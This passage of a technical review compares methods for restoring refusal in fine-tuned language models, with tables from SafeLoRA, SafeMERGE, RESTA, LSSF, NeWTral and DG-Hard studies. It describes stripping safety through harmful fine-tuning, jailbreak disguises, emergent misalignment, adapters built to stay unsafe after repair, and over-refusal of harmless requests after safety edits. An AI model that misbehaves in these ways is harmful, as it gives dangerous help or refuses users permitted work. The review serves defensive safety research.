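If alignment changed only the top-left weight of a layer's 2 × 2 matrix, by 0.5, and the bottom-right weight, by 0.05, then C multiplies the first row of any update by about 0.5 and the second row by about 0.005. If fine-tuning changed only one column, by (0.1, 1), most of the update is in the row that alignment barely changed. Multiplying this column by C gives (0.05, 0.005). The similarity between the two columns is 0.20, below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the method replaces the update.

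The replacement in this example is only 5% as long as the original update, so the layer has almost returned to the parent. A true projection would remove the part of the update outside the alignment directions and leave the rest at full length. C, a faster approximation, also rescales the rest by an amount that depends on the size of V. (If V is square and has an inverse, the exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, reduces to the identity matrix and changes nothing.) Part of SafeLoRA's effect may therefore come from moving selected layers back toward the parent.

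In one experiment that supports this reading, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. Applying the replacement to every layer brought the rate back to 3.0%. It also raised the score for ordinary conversation from 4.54 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the parent. Deleting the whole update would have given almost the same numbers, and since the training data taught nothing useful, the test couldn't show whether the method keeps a new skill.

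A more informative test mixed 1,000 conversations to summarise with the same 100 harmful examples. For Llama-2, the researchers used a threshold of 0.35 to select seven layers, about 11% of the total. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they selected about 35%. They measured summary quality as a word-overlap score in percent and counted an attack as successful if the answer had no refusal phrase.

| Model | Summary quality | Attack success |
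|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 parent | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2 derivative | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2 with SafeLoRA | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3 parent | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3 derivative | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3 with SafeLoRA | 49.0 | 10.3 |

For Llama-2, this is a recovery share of 86% with a task retention of 95%. Since the method changed only seven layers, most of the lost refusal must have depended on those layers, at least in a model trained partly on harmful answers. Training on the summaries alone had raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 9.7%, and the method reduced it to 3.9% with no loss of summary quality. For the mixed training data, adding a few safety examples worked nearly as well as the method, with attack success rates of 10.3% for Llama-2 and 8.5% for Llama-3.

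Safety examples barely helped the model trained on 50,000 ordinary instructions, perhaps because there were so few of them. The attack success rate was still 80% with them, while SafeLoRA cut it from 87% to 7%. SafeLoRA also raised the score for ordinary conversation from 5.06 to 5.62, a little under half of the way back to the parent's 6.31. It therefore restored a much smaller share of the lost capability than of the lost refusal.

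### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but do something else with the layers it flags. They first make a safe model by fine-tuning the aligned parent on between 100 and 2,500 safety examples, such as harmful requests with safe replies. Each flagged layer then gets a mixture of two updates:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Both updates start from the aligned parent, so the formula shrinks the task update to a share α, as interpolation does, and adds part of a new safety update. With α = 0.7, the layer keeps 70% of the task update and gains 30% of the safety update. The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method merged about 30 layers per model.

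The table shows results after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy on those problems, then the percentage of harmful answers to a set of requests called DirectHarm. The baseline labelled "whole merge" mixes in the parent's weights throughout the model, and Djuhera and colleagues credit it to Farn and colleagues.

| Model | Parent | Derivative | Whole merge | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
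|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest rate of harmful answers for all four models and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics or exceeded it. Results were similar for models fine-tuned on biomedical questions, except on Llama-2, where the safety-vector method RESTA produced fewer harmful answers than SafeMERGE (5.8% against 8.1%) but lost most of the gain on the task.

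For three of the models in the table, SafeMERGE's harmful-answer rate was also below the parent's. Recovering lost safety can't fully explain this, because the parent was less safe than the merged models. The extra safety training must have contributed, so these results are better evidence for SafeMERGE making models safer than for it reversing the effects of fine-tuning. SafeLoRA and the whole merge don't use this training, so comparing them with SafeMERGE is somewhat uneven.

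The whole merge may also have had an unfavourable α. On Qwen-2.5 it lost half of the mathematics gain, whereas Farn and colleagues, who chose α by task score, never lost more than a small part of a gain. If α had been chosen the same way here, the whole merge would probably have kept more of the new skill and perhaps less of the refusal.

The choice of layers matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the distance between weights instead of by direction, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below both the parent and the derivative, and harmful answers fell only to 17.4%. A large change to a layer is evidently not a reliable sign of harm. The drop in accuracy also shows that merging only some layers can produce a model that performs worse than either original.

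### A clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues describe SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. Its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, hardly changed, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed the drop in refusal.

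They compared three repairs, each tuned separately: task arithmetic, which adds a safety vector to the whole model; RESTA, which also adds a safety vector; and SafeMERGE, with a threshold of 0.95. The next section covers the first two. The HarmBench and AdvBench percentages are refusal rates, so higher is better.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench | MedMCQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 | – |
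| Derivative | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 | – |
| Task arithmetic, γ = 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, γ = 0.3 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 | 4.3 s |

SafeMERGE did best overall, but it recovered only about half of the loss on HarmBench and 72% of the loss on AdvBench. RESTA left the model slightly worse on AdvBench than no repair did. None of the three methods is plain interpolation with the parent, so we can't tell from this case whether the simplest method would have done as well.

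In a separate run, Seth and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength, which was much worse than no repair. Refusal fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing sensible answers. Interpolation is safer in one respect, because reducing α far enough always recovers a working parent.

The repaired model also handled some individual requests better. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the derivative repeated a stock sentence about regulations without answering or refusing, while the repaired model refused directly. Across 18 such questions, though, the improvement was uneven.

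### Disguised requests and imperfect judges

Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues tested their models with direct requests for harmful help. An attacker may instead use a jailbreak, such as hiding the request inside a story, and a repaired model could be weaker against this than its attack success rate suggests. In the margin example from the theory section, the parent refuses by a margin of 2, and the model at α = 0.3 refuses by only 0.5. Both count as refusals, but a disguise that lowers each margin by 1 would succeed only against the repaired model.

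All the models here are also small by current standards, with at most 9 billion weights. The algebra does not depend on model size, but Farn and colleagues found no consistent trend even between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, so there is little basis for extrapolating to models many times larger.

The scores depend on automated judges and on the choice of requests. WildGuard returns a yes or no and can miss subtle harm, and judges can also misjudge incoherent answers. Seth and colleagues found that one medical derivative of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

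General tests can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular job. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal of ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But in adversarial tests of fair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. A repair raised refusal of ordinary harmful requests above the parent's level but lowered the share of biased answers only to 92%.

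Interpolation restores the parent's faults as well as its strengths. The Qwen parent model fulfilled 9.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. Training on tool use happened to lower this to 8.1%, and merging raised it to 9.4%. Making a model safer than its parent requires something more, such as the extra training in SafeMERGE.

### Broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. It may, for example, recommend violence to someone who asks how to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusal, where the model merely complies with harmful requests it used to decline.

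There is little evidence on whether interpolation removes this broader harm. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports the closest experiments. Using Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they diluted LoRA updates trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice with an unrelated harmless update of matched size. This is similar to interpolating with the parent, but the harmless update also pushes the weights in a new direction.

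Broad misalignment faded quickly. With 75% of the bad medical update left, Qwen gave half as many misaligned answers to general questions as it did with the full update. With 60% left it gave 10% as many, and with 50% left it gave 1% as many. Bad answers to medical questions, which the training had taught directly, lasted longer. With 60% of the update left, the model still gave 37% as many. Across four models and seven mixtures, the trained harm outlasted the broad harm by a statistically clear margin in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never happened.

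Zhou and Rodolà report that scaling the update down, which is the same as interpolating with the parent, gave results in the same direction. When they kept a random 60% of the update's entries and added nothing else, Qwen retained about 30% of the trained harm and at most about 10% of the broad harm. All of these tests used LoRA, so they don't show what happens when fine-tuning changes every weight.

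This order makes safety testing harder. A developer might merge a suspicious model with its parent, test it with general questions and find nothing wrong, even though it still gives dangerous medical advice. When the trained skill is harmless, the order is useful because the side effects fade before the skill does.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and thirteen training sets on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. To know which behaviours a repair has removed, one would have to measure each of them before and after it, not just the overall rate.

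Related methods that keep the model near its parent during training have had some success. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from the parent's. Here, too, the broad harm fell more than the trained harm. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, while bad medical answers fell only from 51.7% to 35.8%.

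The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues taught the model algebra with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean division. The model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, but 1% or less with the penalty. The penalty did not make it harder for the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language that was probably rare in its training data. This may be because the algebra task required the model to contradict what it had already learned, and the penalty discourages moving away from the parent.

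Stopping fine-tuning early also leaves a model closer to its parent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases where misalignment did appear, the model learned the task first, and stopping before it became misaligned kept over 90% of the task performance.

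## Experiments on safety: adding an alignment vector

Interpolation shrinks everything that fine-tuning changed, including the new skill. Adding a safety vector leaves the fine-tuning update at full strength and is meant to cancel only the harm. The idea comes from task arithmetic, in which Ilharco and colleagues add the difference between two models' weights to other models, or subtract it.

One of their experiments made GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic. The researchers first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the fine-tuning update from the original model's weights, which lowered the share from the original 4.8% to 0.8%. The resulting model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the original. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

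They also used weight differences to complete analogies. If A is to B as C is to D, then D should be close to C + (B − A). With an unsafe model as A, its safe version as B and the derivative as C, this gives the repair formula:

θ_repaired = θ_derivative + γ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

(Ilharco and colleagues write λ for the strength γ, and choose it on held-out data.)

### How the vector differs from interpolation

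Suppose the safe model is the parent and the unsafe model is the derivative itself. The formula becomes

θ_repaired = θ_derivative + γ(θ_parent − θ_derivative) = γθ_parent + (1 − γ)θ_derivative

which is interpolation with α = 1 − γ. The vector in this case is the whole fine-tuning update reversed, task learning included. The method only does something different if the vector comes from another pair of models.

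In a toy model with two weights, let the parent be at (0, 0) and the fine-tuned model at (3, 1), where the first number is task learning and the second is damage to safety. Adding the safety vector (0, −1) gives (3, 0), which keeps all the learning and removes all the damage. Interpolating with α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 0.5), which keeps half of each. Interpolation can remove all the damage only by returning to the parent at (0, 0), which also removes all the learning.

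The example assumes that safety and the task are separable, meaning that moving along the direction of the damage doesn't affect the task. It also assumes that someone can find this direction without knowing what the derivative learned. If the vector were (−0.6, −0.8) instead, cancelling the damage would require γ = 1.25 and move the model to (2.25, 0), removing a quarter of the task learning.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a similar assumption behind adding task vectors, that the knowledge for different tasks lies in directions roughly at right angles to each other. It also warns that networks are not linear, so two changes that work separately can interact when combined. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different image tasks were mostly nearly at right angles to each other, but this is only modest support for the assumption, because two random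 directions among millions of weights almost always are too.

Adding a safety vector can also restore safety without reversing any of the changes from fine-tuning. Suppose a model refuses less as the sum of its two weights rises, and learning a task moves the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 0), which weakens refusal. Adding the safety vector (0, −3) gives (3, −3), and the sum is zero again. The model then refuses as much as the parent did, although the first weight is still 3.

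### RESTA

In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the formula to restore lost refusal, and called the method RESTA. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: three of general instructions (in English, Chinese and Hindi), one of programming and one of school mathematics. They did this twice for each dataset, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. To make the unsafe model, they trained the parent further on harmful answers. They made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and added each at half strength (γ = 0.5) to the corresponding models for all five tasks.

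Across three sets of harmful questions, GPT-4 judged 18.6% of the LoRA derivatives' answers harmful before the repair and 5.1% after it. For the fully fine-tuned derivatives, the rate fell from 9.2% to 1.5%, about the same as the parent's. The questions used to make the vector came from a fourth set, so the repair's effect wasn't limited to those questions.

The vector came from English questions in a set called CatQA, and adding it worked less well in other languages. On Chinese and Vietnamese translations of the set, it undid 44% to 67% of the safety loss, depending on the language and the type of fine-tuning, compared with 63% to 79% on the English originals for the same fine-tuned models.

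Adding the vector lowered task scores by an average of 2.41% with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning. These losses look small because the parent could already do much of each task. Task retention, calculated from the same scores, averages about 80% with LoRA and 99% with full fine-tuning.

With LoRA, adding the vector may be little better than interpolation. Under the quadratic account, an interpolated model that keeps 80% of the gain would undo 69% of the damage, and the plain vector undid 73%. With full fine-tuning, the vector seems clearly better. An interpolated model that keeps 99% of the gain would undo only about 19% of the damage, while the vector undid nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test interpolation and the quadratic account describes losses rather than verdicts.

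The 5.1% figure for LoRA also depends on DARE, the random deletion method. DARE set about 30% of the entries in the task update to zero and divided the rest by 0.7, which leaves each entry the same on average. DARE alone reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 18.6% to 17.2%, while the safety vector alone reduced it to 6.2% and the two together to 5.1%. With full fine-tuning, DARE gave no further improvement on these three sets. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that deleting entries leaves fewer that counteract the safety vector. But the remaining entries also get larger, so this can't be the whole explanation.

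The choice of γ matters more. For the derivative trained on Chinese instructions, the task score stayed near its original level until γ reached about 1. But adding a vector at full strength ruined the clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues tried to repair, so a strength that is harmless for one model can be far too high for another.

### Keeping only part of the vector

Training a model to give harmful answers may change more than its refusals. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that a safety vector therefore includes changes that weaken general skills, and they try to remove these before adding it:

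1. Fine-tune the parent on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and subtract the result from the parent to get the safety vector.
2. Give the parent 128 harmful questions together with its own refusals, and record the output of each weight matrix.
3. Find the strongest patterns in those outputs by singular value decomposition, and keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along them.
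4. Add this part to the derivative, with extra weight on the strongest patterns.

In the toy model, if refusals depend only on the second weight, step 3 turns the imperfect vector (−0.6, −0.8) into (0, −0.8). Adding 1.25 times this vector gives (3, 0), and task performance no longer drops.

The method keeps more patterns in some matrices than in others. If pᵢ is a pattern's share of the total squared strength, the method keeps patterns from the strongest down, adding up −pᵢ ln pᵢ until the running total passes a chosen fraction of the sum over all patterns. With shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, it keeps two patterns at a fraction of 0.5 and all four at 0.9.

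Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, sort questions by topic, and answer medical questions in Chinese. They mixed harmful examples into the training data, which made the resulting models very unsafe. Each cell in the table gives the task score, then the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful questions, in percent. The task score is accuracy for the sorting tasks and similarity to reference answers for the medical questions.

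| Model and task | Derivative | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 91 / 26 | 92 / 96 | 92 / 97 |
| Llama, news | 86 / 22 | 69 / 71 | 85 / 100 |
| Qwen, questions | 68 / 28 | 63 / 89 | 68 / 99 |
| Llama, questions | 63 / 22 | 25 / 60 | 64 / 99 |
| Qwen, medicine | 44 / 30 | 34 / 95 | 42 / 96 |
| Llama, medicine | 44 / 24 | 18 / 96 | 42 / 99 |

LSSF restored refusal in every case and lowered task scores by at most two points. RESTA did much worse on Llama, but Zhou and colleagues added its vector at γ = 1, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. A smaller γ would probably have lowered the task scores less, so the table is better evidence that LSSF works than that RESTA fails.

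On AdvBench, the repaired Llama models also refused more harmful requests than their parent did, 99% to 100% compared with 87%. The vector must have added more refusal than fine-tuning had removed. Zhou and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it is unclear whether the repaired models refuse too many of those.

They also tested whether safety can be separated from general skill. They trained the Llama parent to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but cut its score on hard reasoning tasks from 68% to 20%. They then used their method to extract the safety part of this update and added it to the original parent. Refusal again reached 98%, but this time the reasoning score was 69%. At least for this update, the safer behaviour did not depend on the changes that damaged reasoning.

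Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety lies in a small set of directions separate from general skills. Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment because it assumes that the strongest patterns never include the changes that harm general skills.

LSSF needs more data than RESTA because it uses the 128 refusals as well as harmful training data. The exact number of refusals hardly matters, and results on one task were about as good with 64.

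### Learning to translate adapters

A fixed vector can work for many derivatives only if they need roughly the same correction. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) doubt that they do in *You Snooze, You Lose*. They studied LoRA adapters, small files that people download and add to a base model. For each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, they trained pairs of adapters, one on data from the field alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second gives the correction that would have made the first safe.

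On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028. The two adapters of a pair had a similarity of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction can repair every adapter.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each correction could consist of a part that all fields share and a part of its own, at right angles to the shared part and to the other fields' own parts. If the shared part were one sixth as long as the whole correction, the similarity would be 0.028, but the shared part might still be enough to change refusals. Separate training runs also tend to end at different weights for reasons unrelated to safety, which lowers the similarity. RESTA's use of one vector for five tasks suggests that some shared correction exists, although those derivatives all came from an aligned parent.

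To give each adapter its own correction, Arazzi and colleagues trained neural networks that take an unsafe adapter's weights as input and output safer ones. They call the method NeWTral. One of its networks makes small changes that preserve most of the adapter's expertise. Another makes larger changes and usually produces a safer model. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its mean and size, and sets a share g for mixing the two outputs:

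W_repaired = (1 − g)W_small + gW_large

The mixing is needed because the second network, used alone, lowered accuracy on questions in the adapters' own fields by 23 points. It moved adapters from different fields to nearly the same weights, with an average similarity of 0.91, compared with about 0.09 for adapters trained with safety data.

With the router, attack success fell from about 70% to 13% on average across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for adapters trained with safety data from the start. The repair also worked for fields left out of the networks' training, where attack success was at most 6.9 points higher than when the field was included.

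In the same study, three methods that rely on a fixed set of safety directions, including SafeLoRA, reduced attack success by at most a quarter. Arazzi and colleagues did not test plain vector addition, so the comparison doesn't show how much NeWTral improves on RESTA.

In the main experiments, NeWTral added refusal that better training would have provided, rather than restoring refusal that had been lost. The base models were pretrained and had never learned to refuse, so the adapters had no refusal to destroy. The method is therefore useful to someone who downloads an unsafe adapter, but we learn little from these experiments about how fine-tuning removes refusal from an aligned model.

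The results were weaker on 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face, some of which the publishers had deliberately made unsafe. Translation reduced the share of coherent, harmful answers from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, but two became slightly more harmful. A publisher who has a copy of the translator can also design an adapter to stay unsafe after translation. One such adapter answered 85% of harmful questions after translation, while the original version answered 2.5%.

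Most of the work is training a translator for each base model, which requires dozens of pairs of adapters. Repairing an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model then takes about nine minutes and requires no training data.

### When the vector holds the wrong behaviour

A vector restores refusal only if the models used to make it differ in refusal. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained "safety" adapters on 10,000 preferred answers from a human preference dataset, most of which are helpful replies to ordinary requests. Adding only the safety adapter to the aligned Gemma-2 2B raised attack success from 1.5% to 24.5%.

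Paramkusham then added half of each safety adapter to derivatives trained on medical, legal and financial data. Attack success on the two aligned models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, rose by another 1.3 points on average. Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell by about 4 points. The original fine-tuning had raised attack success by only 3.3 points, so there was little refusal to restore, and the result is mainly a warning about the choice of data.

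An earlier version of the same merge did more harm, raising attack success by 9.1 points, because it added the LoRA matrices B and A separately instead of adding their products. The keyword search used for scoring also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made attack success for a legal version of Llama look like 70% when it was 10%.

### Over-refusal

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured over-refusal after adding a vector to models whose refusal behavior had not been weakened. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same harmful prompts, training one to begin its answers with a refusal and the other to begin by complying, then added the difference between the two copies to the original model.

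In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a vector that covered one type of weight matrix throughout the model raised refusal of harmful requests about crime from 42% to 86%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones from 1.2% to 15.4%. Kasliwal and colleagues then restricted the vector to the weights that seemed to matter most for refusal, usually less than 5% of the total. The model still refused 84% of the harmful requests, but only 2.6% of the harmless ones. On Gemma-3-12B, the restriction made almost no difference because the broader vector had caused little over-refusal.

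*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* applies a similar restriction to damaged derivatives. Its method, SPECTRA, starts from the parent's internal activity instead of a difference in weights. The parent's average activity on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones gives a refusal direction r. The method then edits weight matrices in one layer of the derivative:

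W_repaired = W + γrrᵀΠW

Π keeps only the output patterns that are strongest on harmful prompts. If a matrix normally outputs h, the repaired matrix outputs h + γ(rᵀΠh)r. With γ = 0.5, the repair moves the output toward refusal by 2r for a prompt where rᵀΠh is 4, and by 0.1r for one where it is 0.2.

The attack success rate on harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0% for a financial version of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a financial version of Llama-2. Domain knowledge test scores changed by no more than about 3 points for any of the five derivatives. Across all five, the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 15.0 for SafeMERGE. Ordinary instructions are an easy test, though, and requests that sound harmful but are harmless might have revealed more over-refusal.

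Interpolation has an advantage here because it ends at the parent, whose over-refusal the developer can measure in advance. A safety vector has no such endpoint, so increasing γ can push the model well past the parent. Interpolation also needs no harmful data, while RESTA and LSSF need enough of it to make an unsafe model. But a developer can make the safety vector once and use it on many derivatives without giving up a fixed share of what each has learned.

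### What restored refusal says about the loss

When adding a vector restores refusal and the new skill survives, the same weights can support both. The fully fine-tuned RESTA derivatives are good evidence that Llama-2 did not have to lose its refusal behavior to learn mathematics or Chinese instructions.

It is harder to tell whether the vector reversed the original damage or compensated for it. SPECTRA partly answers this for a medical version of Llama-2. At the layer it repaired, the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the parent. Almost none of that drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, because the earlier layers were already sending it a weaker signal. SPECTRA therefore compensated for the damage, at least in this one model, by strengthening the signal at a later point and leaving the cause in place.

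RESTA could be doing either. One way to find out would be to remove from the fine-tuning update only the part that points against the safety vector v, without adding anything else:

Δ_new = Δ − (Δ·v/‖v‖²)v, if Δ·v is negative

In the first toy example, the formula turns the update (3, 1) into (3, 0) and restores safety. In the example where task learning itself weakened refusal, the update (3, 0) has no component opposing (0, −3), so the formula changes nothing and refusal stays weak. Adding the vector would restore refusal in both examples.

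## Studies that measure capability and safety in the same models

Most repair experiments test either old skills or refusal. A mathematics result from one study is hard to compare with a refusal result from another because the parent models, training data and strength of the repair all differ. Measuring both traits in the same fine-tuned models, before and after the same repair, avoids this problem. It is the most direct way to find out whether capability and safety are lost and restored in similar ways, other than examining the models' internals.

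Measuring capability and safety in the same model is better for finding differences between them than for proving that their losses share a cause. If a derivative gets worse at mathematics but still refuses harmful requests, whatever damaged its mathematics did not damage refusal. If it loses and then recovers both capability and safety, as Farn and colleagues' LLaMA derivatives did with instruction-following and refusal, the two losses may or may not have the same cause.

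### How DG-Hard filters an update

Abro and Tahir tested how their spectral filter, DG-Hard, affects both capability and safety. It is named after David Donoho and Matan Gavish, the statisticians who worked out its threshold. The filter treats the weak patterns in an update as noise from training on small batches of examples, each of which pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Training doesn't remove this noise if it makes no difference to the new task, but it may still harm old skills.

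Random-matrix theory predicts how strong the patterns in pure noise can be. If the entries of an n × n matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, practically all of its singular values are below 2σ√n. The threshold τ is a little higher:

τ = (4/√3)σ√n ≈ 2.31σ√n

A pattern only just above the noise limit is so mixed with noise that keeping it adds more error than deleting it. The value of σ is unknown, but the median singular value of pure noise is about 0.81σ√n, and a few strong patterns barely change the median. The cutoff of 2.31σ√n is therefore about 2.86 times the median. For example, if n = 4,096 and σ = 0.0001, the median is about 0.0052 and the cutoff is about 0.0148.

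DG-Hard then adds the surviving patterns back to the parent's weights:

W_repaired = W_parent + Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ (for sᵢ > τ)

Each s is a pattern's strength, and the vectors u and v give its direction.

In one layer of a Llama derivative, DG-Hard kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. Abro and Tahir also measured the whole filtered update for two derivatives and found that its length was 31% of the original for one and 19% for the other. By this measure, DG-Hard moves the weights further back toward the parent than interpolation at α = 0.5 does, although it keeps the strongest patterns whole.

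The evidence that the deleted part is noise is weaker than it looks. In the Llama layer, the deleted part's singular values closely matched the theoretical curve for noise, scoring 94 out of 100 on Abro and Tahir's measure of fit. But singular values describe only how strong the patterns are. A matrix with the same singular values as a random one, but with meaningful directions, would fit the curve just as well.

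### Fourteen derivatives and nine benchmarks

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, including answering medical exam questions (MedQA), picking out sentences that answer a question (WikiQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande). They tested each of the 14 derivatives on nine other benchmarks, counting a drop of at least 3 points as damage and a rise of at least 3 points as an incidental gain. Of the 126 results, 30 showed damage and 55 showed gains.

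| Measure | DG-Hard | Interpolation, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage healed | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Incidental gains kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Unchanged results left unharmed | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Task score as a share of the derivative's | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The difference in damage healed is within the margins of error, which are about 5 points for each method. DG-Hard's advantage is that it keeps more of the incidental gains. The advantage also varies by model: on a score that balances old and new abilities, DG-Hard scored highest for six of the seven Qwen derivatives, but for only one of the seven Llama derivatives, where interpolation scored highest for four.

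The interpolation results fit the theory quite well. The quadratic account predicts that α = 0.5 will repair 75% of the damage, and the measured figure is 76.3%. Incidental gains on other skills should fade faster than gains on the new task, because training did not minimize the loss on those skills. If an incidental gain grows in direct proportion to α, 50% of it would remain at α = 0.5, which is close to the measured 55.8%.

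The last row of the table overstates how much of the fine-tuning gain both methods keep, because it doesn't subtract the parent's accuracy. Training on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 48.6% to 68.0%. DG-Hard left it at 60.4%, keeping only 61% of the gain, and interpolation left it at 61.8%, keeping 68%.

Training Qwen on MedQA caused the worst damage. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard raised it to 81.6% and interpolation raised it to 85.9%, recovering 88% and 92% of the loss. Both repaired models kept the whole gain on medical questions.

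This derivative could probably still do arithmetic. It solved 26.4% of the much harder competition problems in Math-500, compared with 53.2% for the parent. A model that could really solve only 1% of school problems would not do that well. The four benchmarks on which its score fell all require a written answer, while the four on which its score rose are all multiple choice. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, its score rose from 50.6% to 87.8%, and medical training is unlikely to have improved its common sense that much. More likely, the model learned to answer as if taking a multiple-choice exam, which helped on the multiple-choice tests and hurt on those that require written answers.

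In their appendices, Abro and Tahir compare DG-Hard with interpolation at roughly equal repair size, although only for two derivatives. They adjusted DG-Hard to keep about half of the update's length, as interpolation at α = 0.5 does. For Qwen trained on Winogrande, the filtered model scored 87.1% on HellaSwag and the interpolated one 60.9%. The filtered model also did better on the new task (89.3% to 85.7%). Interpolation recovered more of the damage on ARC, a set of school science questions (81.7% to 75.3%). The filter was again better at keeping gains but no better at repairing damage.

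Deleting random entries of the update was the closest thing to a random control. For the same derivative, this brought GSM8K back to 92.4%, almost the parent's score, but lowered HellaSwag to 47.3%, below the parent's. The randomly pruned update was only 35% as long as the original, so the comparison was not properly matched. Neither the random control nor the size-matched one included a safety test.

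### Six safety cases

Abro and Tahir also measured safety for three of the seven tasks. They used HarmBench to measure refusal of harmful requests, XSTest to measure over-refusal, and StrongREJECT to score the severity of harm from 0 to 1. The next table gives refusal rates for the parent, the derivative and the model repaired with DG-Hard, followed by recovery shares calculated from the published scores. The capability column gives the average share across the benchmarks on which that derivative lost at least 3 points.

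| Derivative | Refusal rate, % | Refusal recovered | Capability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 / 81.0 / 94.5 | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 / 100.0 / 97.0 | no loss | 70% |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 / 99.5 / 91.5 | no loss | 111% |
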